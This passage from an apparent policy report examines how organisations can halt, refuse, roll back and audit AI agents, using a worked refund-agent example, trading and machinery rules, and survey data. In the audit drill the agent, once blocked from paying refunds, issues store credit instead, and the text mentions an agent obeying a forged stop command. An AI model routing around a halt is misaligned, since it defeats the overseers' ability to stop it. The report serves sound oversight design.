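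Voluntary guidance might not leave companies free to choose either. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. They warn that compliance costs burden small firms more. This is a reason for NIST to be careful about what it names, even in voluntary guidance.

### The case for explicit rules

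Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues for specific controls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from AI. An organisation that uses an agent can keep the authority to shut it down but lose the ability to, because staff forget how to work without it.

Mallah wants the monitoring systems for riskier agents to be able to trigger a shutdown automatically, since an agent may act faster than a person can respond to an alert. He also wants a person to approve irreversible actions, and users to have one simple interface for ending an agent, revoking its logins and reviewing what it did. A company could try to follow a general duty to "manage identified risks" without thinking of any of these measures.

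Perez argues that any party controlling a point where an agent could be halted should have a legal duty to maintain the ability to halt it there, and to use it when ordered. The parties would also need a joint plan before the agent goes into use. The EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but not on their duties to each other when the system has to stop.

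Perez uses the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, to show what happens without such a duty. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit".

For serious and imminent harm, Perez proposes emergency powers over infrastructure, such as the companies that host models or supply computing power. An order would have to:

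- identify the activity to stop and limit the disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary;
- set conditions for restarting, and specify who may certify that the company has met them.

The affected companies could also ask for a prompt review. These limits matter because an authority with broad powers can do a lot of damage by mistake.

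Perez also expects some stops to fail. He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities keep a minimum service running without AI, and that physical equipment controlled by an agent have a manual stop that anyone present can use. He would also delay some actions before they take effect and keep copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them. These last two proposals would help the refund company most, since it could use the one-hour delay described earlier and a protected copy of its account records.

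However, requiring a stop at every possible site, down to the chips and the power supply, seems excessive for ordinary business software. The proposal is more convincing for agents that could cause serious harm across several companies' systems.

### What a stop can cost

Halting the refund agent for half an hour delays 1,200 refunds. If the agent was working properly, those customers wait unnecessarily. In other settings a halt can do far more harm, which is why California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to consider how a shutdown might affect critical infrastructure.

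How often this happens depends on the trigger. Suppose 2% of the agent's refunds fail the company's check for harmless reasons, such as a parcel the warehouse hasn't scanned yet, and the company checks 20 refunds every five minutes, day and night. The table compares three triggers, assuming refunds fail independently of each other.

| The company halts the agent if | False halts | Chance of a halt at each check if a fault makes 20% of refunds fail |
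|---|---|---|
| More than two of 20 fail | About two a day | 79% |
| More than four of 20 fail | About one every three months | 37% |
| More than two of 20 fail, and then more than two of a second 20 | About one every ten weeks | 63% |

Halting whenever more than two fail, as suggested earlier, would needlessly delay about 2,400 refunds a day if each halt lasted half an hour. Checking a second sample immediately prevents nearly all the false halts and still catches most faults quickly, so it is the best of the three options.

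People can also try to misuse a stop control. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's name shows how easily someone could forge a stop command. Perez argues that something other than the agent should confirm who sent the command and whether they have the authority to give it. Otherwise a competitor could halt the refund agent on the year's busiest shopping day, or the agent could dismiss a genuine command as a forgery.

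Attackers may target the safety mechanism itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that would bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Making a stop button hard to find is a poor way to prevent misuse. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, then ordered prominent signs after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the death described earlier. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. The publicity about the death may have helped as much as the campaign.

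### What happened when financial rules named the power

EU rules on algorithmic trading combine a general duty with an explicit requirement. The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. A more detailed regulation, (EU) 2017/589, adds that a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Both laws have applied since January 2018.

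The detailed regulation also sets requirements around the kill function. A firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. Monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. The kill function cancels unexecuted orders but doesn't reverse completed trades.

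The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a more general approach in its 2010 market access rule. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage financial, regulatory and other risks. The rule specifies some controls, including preset limits on credit or capital and the rejection of erroneous orders, but it doesn't mention a kill switch.

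On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software installation. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading code to seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had not used for years, and the new setup accidentally switched it on. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made about four million trades in 45 minutes.

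Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because the old function then started running on those servers too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically blocked new orders when the account passed it.

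The rule was clear enough about preventing the fault at Knight. It required controls that would reject erroneous orders and enforce financial limits, and the SEC found that Knight's were inadequate. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

The answer is less clear for stopping the fault. Knight had no adequate written guidance for staff on responding to a serious malfunction, and the SEC counted this against it under the general wording. So the SEC could use the general duty to punish Knight afterwards, but the duty hadn't specified beforehand what staff should be able to do at 9:35 that morning. The prospect of losing $460 million should have been a much stronger incentive than a $12 million penalty, but even that prospect hadn't led Knight to work this out for itself.

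The Knight case is therefore better evidence that the firm didn't obey its duties than that general duties can't work. A kill function like the EU's probably wouldn't have been enough either. Staff would still have had to decide to use it, and cancelling the unexecuted orders once would have left the system free to send more. An automatic block tied to the $2 million limit could have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to intervene.

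Explicitly requiring the power doesn't guarantee a good result either. The UK kept the EU's kill-function rule when it left the EU. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London, who meant to sell $58 million of shares, created orders worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked some of the orders, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader had been able to click past a pop-up containing 711 warnings. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million for failings in its controls.

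### What machinery rules add

Machinery law is a better model for a stop rule because it covers exceptions and restarting. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, manufacturers must fit machines with an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. The stop must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only make restarting possible.

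The directive exempts a machine if an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because the machine would take just as long to stop. It also treats the emergency stop as a backup for other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't install one in place of a guard. These two provisions answer much of the case for general duties, because they show that a rule can explicitly require a power and still allow for systems that don't need it.

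The technical standards are more detailed. Perez cites one under which a single human action triggers the emergency stop, which overrides all the machine's other functions. Another distinguishes cutting the power immediately from slowing the machine under control before cutting it. The designer has to choose the type of stop in advance.

California's refinery rules address a different problem, which is that the person who notices a danger may not be allowed to act. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The refund company could likewise let a clerk who notices something wrong recommend a shutdown and give a supervisor the authority to order it.

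Aviation shows that such rules may not be followed. Pilots have the controls and the authority to abandon a landing approach, and written rules require them to do so if it becomes unstable. But Perez cites research showing that they do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

### Criteria for choosing

None of these sources provides a test for when a general duty is enough. The five conditions in the table below are an inference from the cases, and nobody has tested them in practice. Any one of them is a good reason to state the power explicitly.

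| Condition | Why a general duty is too weak | Does it apply to the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Effects become final before ordinary incident response would act | People have no time to work out who should do what | Yes, refunds are final after 30 minutes and emails at once |
| Several firms control the parts | Each firm can manage its own risk while the system keeps running | Yes, if the software firm controls the logins |
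| Authority and access lie with different people | The person who may order a halt can't carry it out, or the reverse | Yes, if the supervisor needs the firm to revoke a login |
| Halting is itself dangerous | Staff need to know the safe order of steps beforehand | Yes, if staff can cancel refunds only through the agent |
| The framework relied on is only advisory | The organisation can drop the power when it becomes inconvenient | Yes, if the company relies on NIST's framework |

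An explicit requirement can be in a company policy, a contract or a law. If the only problem is that a framework is advisory, the company can write the power to refuse, stop and roll back into its own policy. If several firms control the system, they need a contract, because a company's policy doesn't bind its supplier. The case for a law is strongest when the harm falls on people who have no say in the policy or the contract, such as job applicants.

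A general duty may be enough if a person decides whether to act on the AI system's advice, the effects are slow and reversible, and a tested recovery control covers those effects. The letter-drafting tool could meet all three conditions. Staff read each draft, a bad letter stays on the computer until someone sends it, and the company can restore an earlier version of the file.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) supports the emphasis on human decisions. It distinguishes uses in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect from those in which the output is the final action, and describes rollback and undo as especially important when there is no review. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for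 a person.

But a person has to actually make the decision. In the experiments described earlier, people often followed biased recommendations they were free to reject. If the refund company gave a clerk a second and a half to approve each payment, the agent would in effect be making the decisions.

The CV-screening system falls between these examples. Its mistakes take effect overnight, and the software firm controls the updates. A recruiter who notices a fault may have no access to the pause control. That is enough to justify an explicit requirement for the power to stop the system. The case for explicitly requiring rollback is weaker, because the employer can usually reverse rejections one by one until the job is filled.

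A design change can also change whether a general duty is enough. The one-day hold described earlier would remove most of the conditions in the table, as long as clerks checked the held refunds properly. The company could then rely on a general duty if it made the hold compulsory.

### A model clause for the refund agent

Without that hold, the company needs a clause like the one below in its policy and matching terms in its contract with the software firm. The numbers in the clause suit this agent but would be wrong for many others.

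| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every five minutes, the monitoring program shall compare 20 recent refunds with the record of returned products. If more than two fail, it shall immediately check another 20. If more than two of those fail, it shall alert the shift supervisor and the deputy. It shall also alert them if more than 50 of the refunds checked in the past six hours have failed. |
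| Named role | The shift supervisor shall halt the agent unless the supervisor can show that the alert is false. If the supervisor doesn't answer within two minutes, the deputy shall take over. Any clerk may ask either of them to halt the agent at any time. |
| Time limit | If nobody has halted the agent or shown that the alert is false within five minutes of the alert, the monitoring program shall halt the agent. |
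| Scope | The halt shall block the agent's payments, store credit, emails and changes to account records, including queued requests, retries and any backup model. The agent shall have no access to the halt control. If the software firm controls a login, it shall confirm the caller's identity and revoke the login within two minutes. |
| Safe state | No refund or email shall leave the system. Staff shall still be able to cancel recent refunds without using the agent. New requests shall wait in a queue, and staff shall tell customers about the delay. |
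| Reversal and rollback | Staff shall start cancelling wrong refunds within five minutes of the halt, oldest first, and shall be able to cancel 400 in 20 minutes at any hour. They shall load the last clean copy of the account records into a separate database and use it to correct only the agent's entries. |
| Records | The company shall record the times of the alert, the decision, the halt and the last payment, who acted, and what happened to each refund. It shall keep these records where the agent can't change them. |
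| Restart | The finance manager may restart the agent after staff have found the cause, cleared the queue of wrong requests and run 100 test refunds without an error. |

The company should also hold each email until its refund is final.

With the fault starting at 10:10, the check at 10:15 would raise the alert and the agent would stop by 10:20. It would have issued 400 wrong refunds, worth $20,000, compared with $90,000 in the original case. If ten clerks started cancelling at 10:25, each at two refunds a minute, they would finish at 10:45, having cancelled every refund before it became final. None of the wrong emails would have gone out.

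The requirement to cancel 400 refunds in 20 minutes matters as much as the stop. Without it, the company might have only two clerks at night. They could cancel 100 refunds before the rest became final, and the company would lose $15,000 on the other 300. The company can choose how to meet the requirement, for example by hiring more clerks or building a tool that cancels refunds in bulk, so it keeps some of the freedom that supporters of general duties want.

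The six-hour total is meant to catch smaller faults. If a fault raised the share of refunds that fail the check from 2% to 5%, the five-minute checks would take about 15 hours on average to raise an alert. By then the agent would have issued about 1,050 wrong refunds, worth more than $50,000, and nearly all would be final. The six-hour total would reveal the fault after about three hours, when the wrong refunds would be worth about $11,000.

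## What would an audit look for?

An auditor at the refund company would use the model clause as the audit criterion and look for evidence that each power works when someone needs it.

### Why the wording decides the finding

Suppose the refund company can't halt its agent. Under the model clause, the auditor records a nonconformity, because the policy states that the shift supervisor "shall halt the agent". Under NIST's voluntary framework, the auditor can only recommend a stop control. The same is true under the Chinese guidelines from 2026 that Perez lists, which call for service providers to set up emergency intervention mechanisms but aren't binding.

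*prEN 18286* (2025), a draft from the European AI standards committee CEN/CLC JTC 21, narrows what an auditor can treat as a requirement. The draft covers how providers manage quality under the EU AI Act. It defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory", omitting the words "generally implied" from ISO's usual definition. An auditor using this draft therefore couldn't base a finding on custom alone.

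The same draft reduces the need for implied requirements by making providers translate the law's demands, including those on human oversight, into explicit, verifiable features. Their test plans must include measurable pass criteria, such as numerical limits. The CV-screening firm might turn the AI Act's "come to a halt in a safe state" into "scoring stops within 60 seconds and no rejection email leaves the system". The firm chooses the 60-second limit, but an auditor can then test whether the system meets it.

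### Who does the checking

In an internal audit, an organisation audits itself or pays someone else to do it. Customers can also audit a supplier, and independent bodies can audit either. CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging, calls these first-, second- and third-party audits. A conformity assessment under the AI Act is instead meant to establish, before a system goes on sale, that it meets the Act's requirements.

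| Check | Who does it | What they check against | What a missing stop control means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, or someone acting for it | Any criteria the company has adopted, including its own policy | A nonconformity if the policy requires a stop |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An independent certification body | The standard and the company's own risk treatment plan | A nonconformity if the plan includes a stop |
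| Conformity assessment | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | The provider can't properly declare that the system complies, if it needs a stop |
| Inspection | A public authority | The AI Act | Possible grounds for an order to correct, withdraw or recall the system |

Only internal audit and certification are likely to matter to the refund company, because its agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The company could also audit the software firm that supplies the agent, if their contract allows this.

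ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for the certification bodies. A body may not advise a client on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. Otherwise an auditor could certify a stop procedure they had helped to write. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI.

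Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential records, such as those on how well its controls work. If the body can't audit the management system adequately without them, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. A company that keeps its shutdown logs secret therefore can't count on being certified, though the body may decide that other evidence is enough.

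The CV-screening firm must carry out its own conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes this self-assessment, called internal control, for systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services. Biometric systems, in point 1, may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for this work. AI systems in products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in the law on those products.

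Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* describes how a firm checks its own quality management system and examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. The firm also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Under this procedure, the Act doesn't require anyone outside the firm to test the stop button before the firm sells the system. Under the notified-body procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside body examines the quality system and the documentation, then carries out continuing surveillance.

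An authority usually gets involved later, when it has reason to suspect a risk. It can request documents and the automatic logs that the provider controls, and EU product-safety law also lets it inspect premises without notice. An unannounced inspection is harder to prepare for than a certification audit, but people may already have been harmed by then.

### Evidence that a control exists and evidence that it works

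A control is well designed if it would deal with the risk when everyone followed it. The auditor must separately judge whether it operated well over a particular period. SOC 2 reports, which US accountants issue on service companies, therefore come in two types. A type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months.

The refund company's five-minute limit is good design because it leaves time to cancel refunds. To show that the limit worked in practice, the company needs records of how quickly staff responded to every alert in the audit period. Real alerts are rare, so the company also needs drills. A few successful drills prove little, because a stop that failed one time in five would still have about a 26% chance of passing six in a row.

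The following table covers the main evidence for refusal, stopping, reversal and rollback.

| Evidence | What the auditor checks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | It sets a trigger, a role, a time limit, a scope and conditions for restarting | It may describe a control that no longer exists |
| Named person and deputy | Both still work there, know their role and cover every shift | Both may be away on the same night |
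| Access rights | The people with authority can use every control they need | The deputy may be able to stop payments but not emails |
| Logs of refusals, overrides, stops and reversals | Who acted, when, why and what happened next | The agent's own log may leave out some of its actions |
| Timed drills | The time from the alert to the last action that took effect | Staff may know the date in advance |
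| Restore tests | The backup loads, and staff can repair wrong entries without losing correct ones | The backup may load but lack a day's data |
| Supplier contract | Response times, hours of cover and the right to run tests | Nobody may answer the emergency number |
| Restart approvals | The right person approved the restart beforehand, with the required test results | Someone may have filled in the form afterwards |

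Refusals need particular care because they may leave no record. If a clerk refuses a proposed refund, the payment service never receives a request, so it has no record of the refusal. To show that staff ever refuse refunds, the company has to log proposals as well as payments.

### What a very low override rate shows

Suppose the CV-screening system scores 1,000 applications a week and recruiters override only five scores, or 0.5%. The employer might present this as proof that the system is accurate. If recruiters never override a correct score by mistake, then:

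*override rate = share of scores that are wrong × share of wrong scores that recruiters correct*

If 0.5% of the scores are wrong, recruiters correct all of them. But after the faulty update in the earlier example, the system wrongly rejects 90 people a week, so five overrides would mean that recruiters caught fewer than 6% of them. The override rate is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from it which one is true.

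A better test is to add 50 fictional applications with scores that the auditor knows are wrong. The low override rate is reassuring if recruiters correct 45 of them, but not if they correct only three. The auditor should also check how long recruiters spend on each application and whether overriding a score requires filling in a long form. A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, since recruiters may be replacing good scores with worse ones.

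A stop log with no entries can be just as misleading. By chance alone, the refund company's check should raise a false alert about once every ten weeks, so the chance of having none in six months is about 7%. An auditor who found an empty log should first make sure the monitoring program was running.

### What the logging standards would add

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and two draft standards describe how. Both are due in mid-2027, before the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems apply.

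Under the European draft standard prEN 18229-1, logs should let an authority or the provider work out how a system was functioning and check that it stayed within its intended purpose. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must make sure the logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For the CV-screening system, this could mean keeping logs for longer than the Act's six-month minimum, because an applicant may take a year to discover a pattern of unfair rejections.

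The draft's definition of an "event" also includes an expected change that doesn't occur. A stop that should have fired but didn't, like the one at OpenAI in September 2026, would fit it. But the provider still has to decide which events are relevant, so a system may not have to log every missed stop.

The international draft, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, lists a user's override as an example of an event to log and has a clause on events that human oversight triggers. Providers who use timestamps must explain how precise the timestamps are. This matters when an auditor checks a five-minute limit, because two clocks that are three minutes apart could make a failure look like a pass.

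### Auditing the refund agent

Suppose the refund company has used the model clause for six months and asks an internal auditor to check it. The auditor requests:

- every version of the policy in force during the period;
- the rota of supervisors and deputies;
- a list of who can revoke each of the agent's logins;
- the logs of alerts, refusals, halts and cancelled refunds, along with the payment service's own records;
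- the results of past drills and restore tests;
- the contract with the software firm;
- the restart approvals.

The auditor then runs an unannounced drill at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, using a test copy of the agent. The copy processes the usual 40 refunds a minute but makes no real payments.

1. At 02:01 the auditor introduces a fault that makes every refund wrong.
2. At 02:05 the monitoring program finds the fault and alerts the supervisor and the deputy.
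3. At 02:07 the supervisor still hasn't answered, so the deputy takes over.
4. At 02:09 the deputy blocks payments, emails and changes to account records, then phones the software firm, which controls the login for store credit.
5. The agent can no longer pay refunds, so it starts issuing store credit instead.
6. At 02:52 someone at the firm finally answers the phone and revokes the login.

The payments stopped after four minutes, within the limit, but the agent issued store credit for another 43 minutes. In real use that would have been 1,720 wrong credits, worth $86,000 at $50 each. The automatic halt didn't help, because the deputy had already recorded the agent as halted.

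For the restore test, the auditor prepares a database with 400 wrong entries from the agent and 30 address changes that customers made after the last clean backup. Staff take six hours to load the backup separately, correct all 400 entries and keep all 30 new addresses.

The auditor grades nonconformities using definitions from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't.

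| Result | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone halts payments within five minutes of the alert | The payment service's records show the last test payment at 02:09 |
| Minor nonconformity | Staff run 100 test refunds without an error before each restart | Two of the three restarts in the period met this, but staff ran only 80 before the other |
| Major nonconformity | The halt blocks store credit, and the firm revokes a login within two minutes | The firm took 43 minutes, and the agent issued 1,720 credits |

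The 20 missing test refunds are a minor finding because the shortfall happened once and none of the other 80 failed. If staff had skipped the tests before all three restarts, the auditor could reasonably call that a major finding, since the company would have had no working control over restarts.

The restore also passes, even though six hours seems slow. The model clause sets no time limit for correcting the account records, so the auditor can suggest one but can't record a nonconformity.

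The company now has to fix the store-credit problem. CEN/CLC JTC 21's draft on quality management, which adapts a clause of ISO/IEC 42001, gives a sensible order: the organisation corrects the problem and deals with its consequences, finds the cause, looks for similar problems elsewhere and later reviews whether the correction worked. The company could take over the store-credit login, check whether the firm controls any other logins, and repeat the drill on another night.

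### How many companies could produce this evidence

Many AI agents have a documented way to stop them, but few studies show whether it works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 prominent general-purpose agents, based on what was public by 31 December 2025. It records 45 kinds of information about each agent, including whether users can stop it.

They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could work autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If the refund company used such a platform, its deputy might have to stop the agents that answer customers' questions to stop the one that pays refunds.

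Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit. The published findings include no figure for rollback.

These numbers are based on documents, and the researchers didn't test the stop controls. Some agents may have a stop control that their developers never described publicly, and some documented controls may not work. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some of the products have probably changed since then.

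A poll of people who work with AI systems is less encouraging. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, reports in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's earlier release from the same poll, *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), reports that 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour.

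SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports that only 21% of 681 European respondents thought their organisation could stop an AI system within half an hour. The refund company would need to be faster than that, because its 30 minutes also include detecting the fault.

A respondent who doesn't know about a shutdown process may still work for a company that has one. Several respondents could also work for the same organisation, because the poll counted individuals. But the respondents included auditors, security staff and governance specialists, and if they don't know how to halt a system, a shift supervisor may not know either.

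### Rules that software can read

Software could do some of this checking if companies wrote their rules in a form it can read. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes attaching a structured file to each agent. The file lists which actions the agent may take, which it may not take and which it must pass to a person. It also specifies what to log, how long to keep the logs and which failures require an immediate review.

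One example covers a bank's payments agent. The agent may pay up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks and the payment looks low-risk. It must hand the decision to a person if the risk score is 0.70 or higher, or if the customer is sending 1,000 or more to a new recipient. It must refuse if the customer has failed identity checks. The bank keeps the logs for 90 days and reviews the results every 14 days. An override without approval from two people counts as a serious failure.

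An auditor could compare two versions of such a file to see when a limit changed, or run old log entries through the rules to find payments the agent should not have made. This would be much quicker than reading thousands of entries by hand.

The approach has gaps in how it stops an agent. A rule can only allow an action, deny it or pass it to a person, so the format has no separate instruction to halt the agent. A company could write a rule that denies every payment after too many failed checks, but that wouldn't clear payments already in a queue. The file includes a plan for undoing a change, but the plan doesn't reverse payments that have already gone out. The bank's rules would probably also have let the wrong $50 refunds through, because no rule checks whether a customer returned anything.

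The evidence for Policy Cards is still thin. Mavračić wrote example files for banking, healthcare and defence, and checked them with software that looks for missing sections and inconsistent dates. The examples show that one format can hold rules for quite different settings, but not that an agent would obey them. Mavračić reports no trial in a working business. He also suggests that agents could enforce their own rules, but the model clause doesn't allow this for the halt control.

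### What a good result can't guarantee

Even an unannounced drill is easier than an emergency. The fault the auditor planted made every refund wrong, so the first check caught it. A smaller fault could take hours to find. The software firm could also respond more slowly in a real incident. If it sent a faulty update to 200 customers, they might all phone its night desk at once, and it could take hours to reach the last of them, even if it had answered a single test call within two minutes.

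Under ISO/IEC 42006, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The software firm therefore can't use its certificate to label the refund agent as certified. The certificate might not even cover the agent, because a company can limit certification to part of its business. Before relying on the certificate, the refund company should check that the scope includes the agent and that the firm hasn't removed the stop control from its statement of applicability since the audit.
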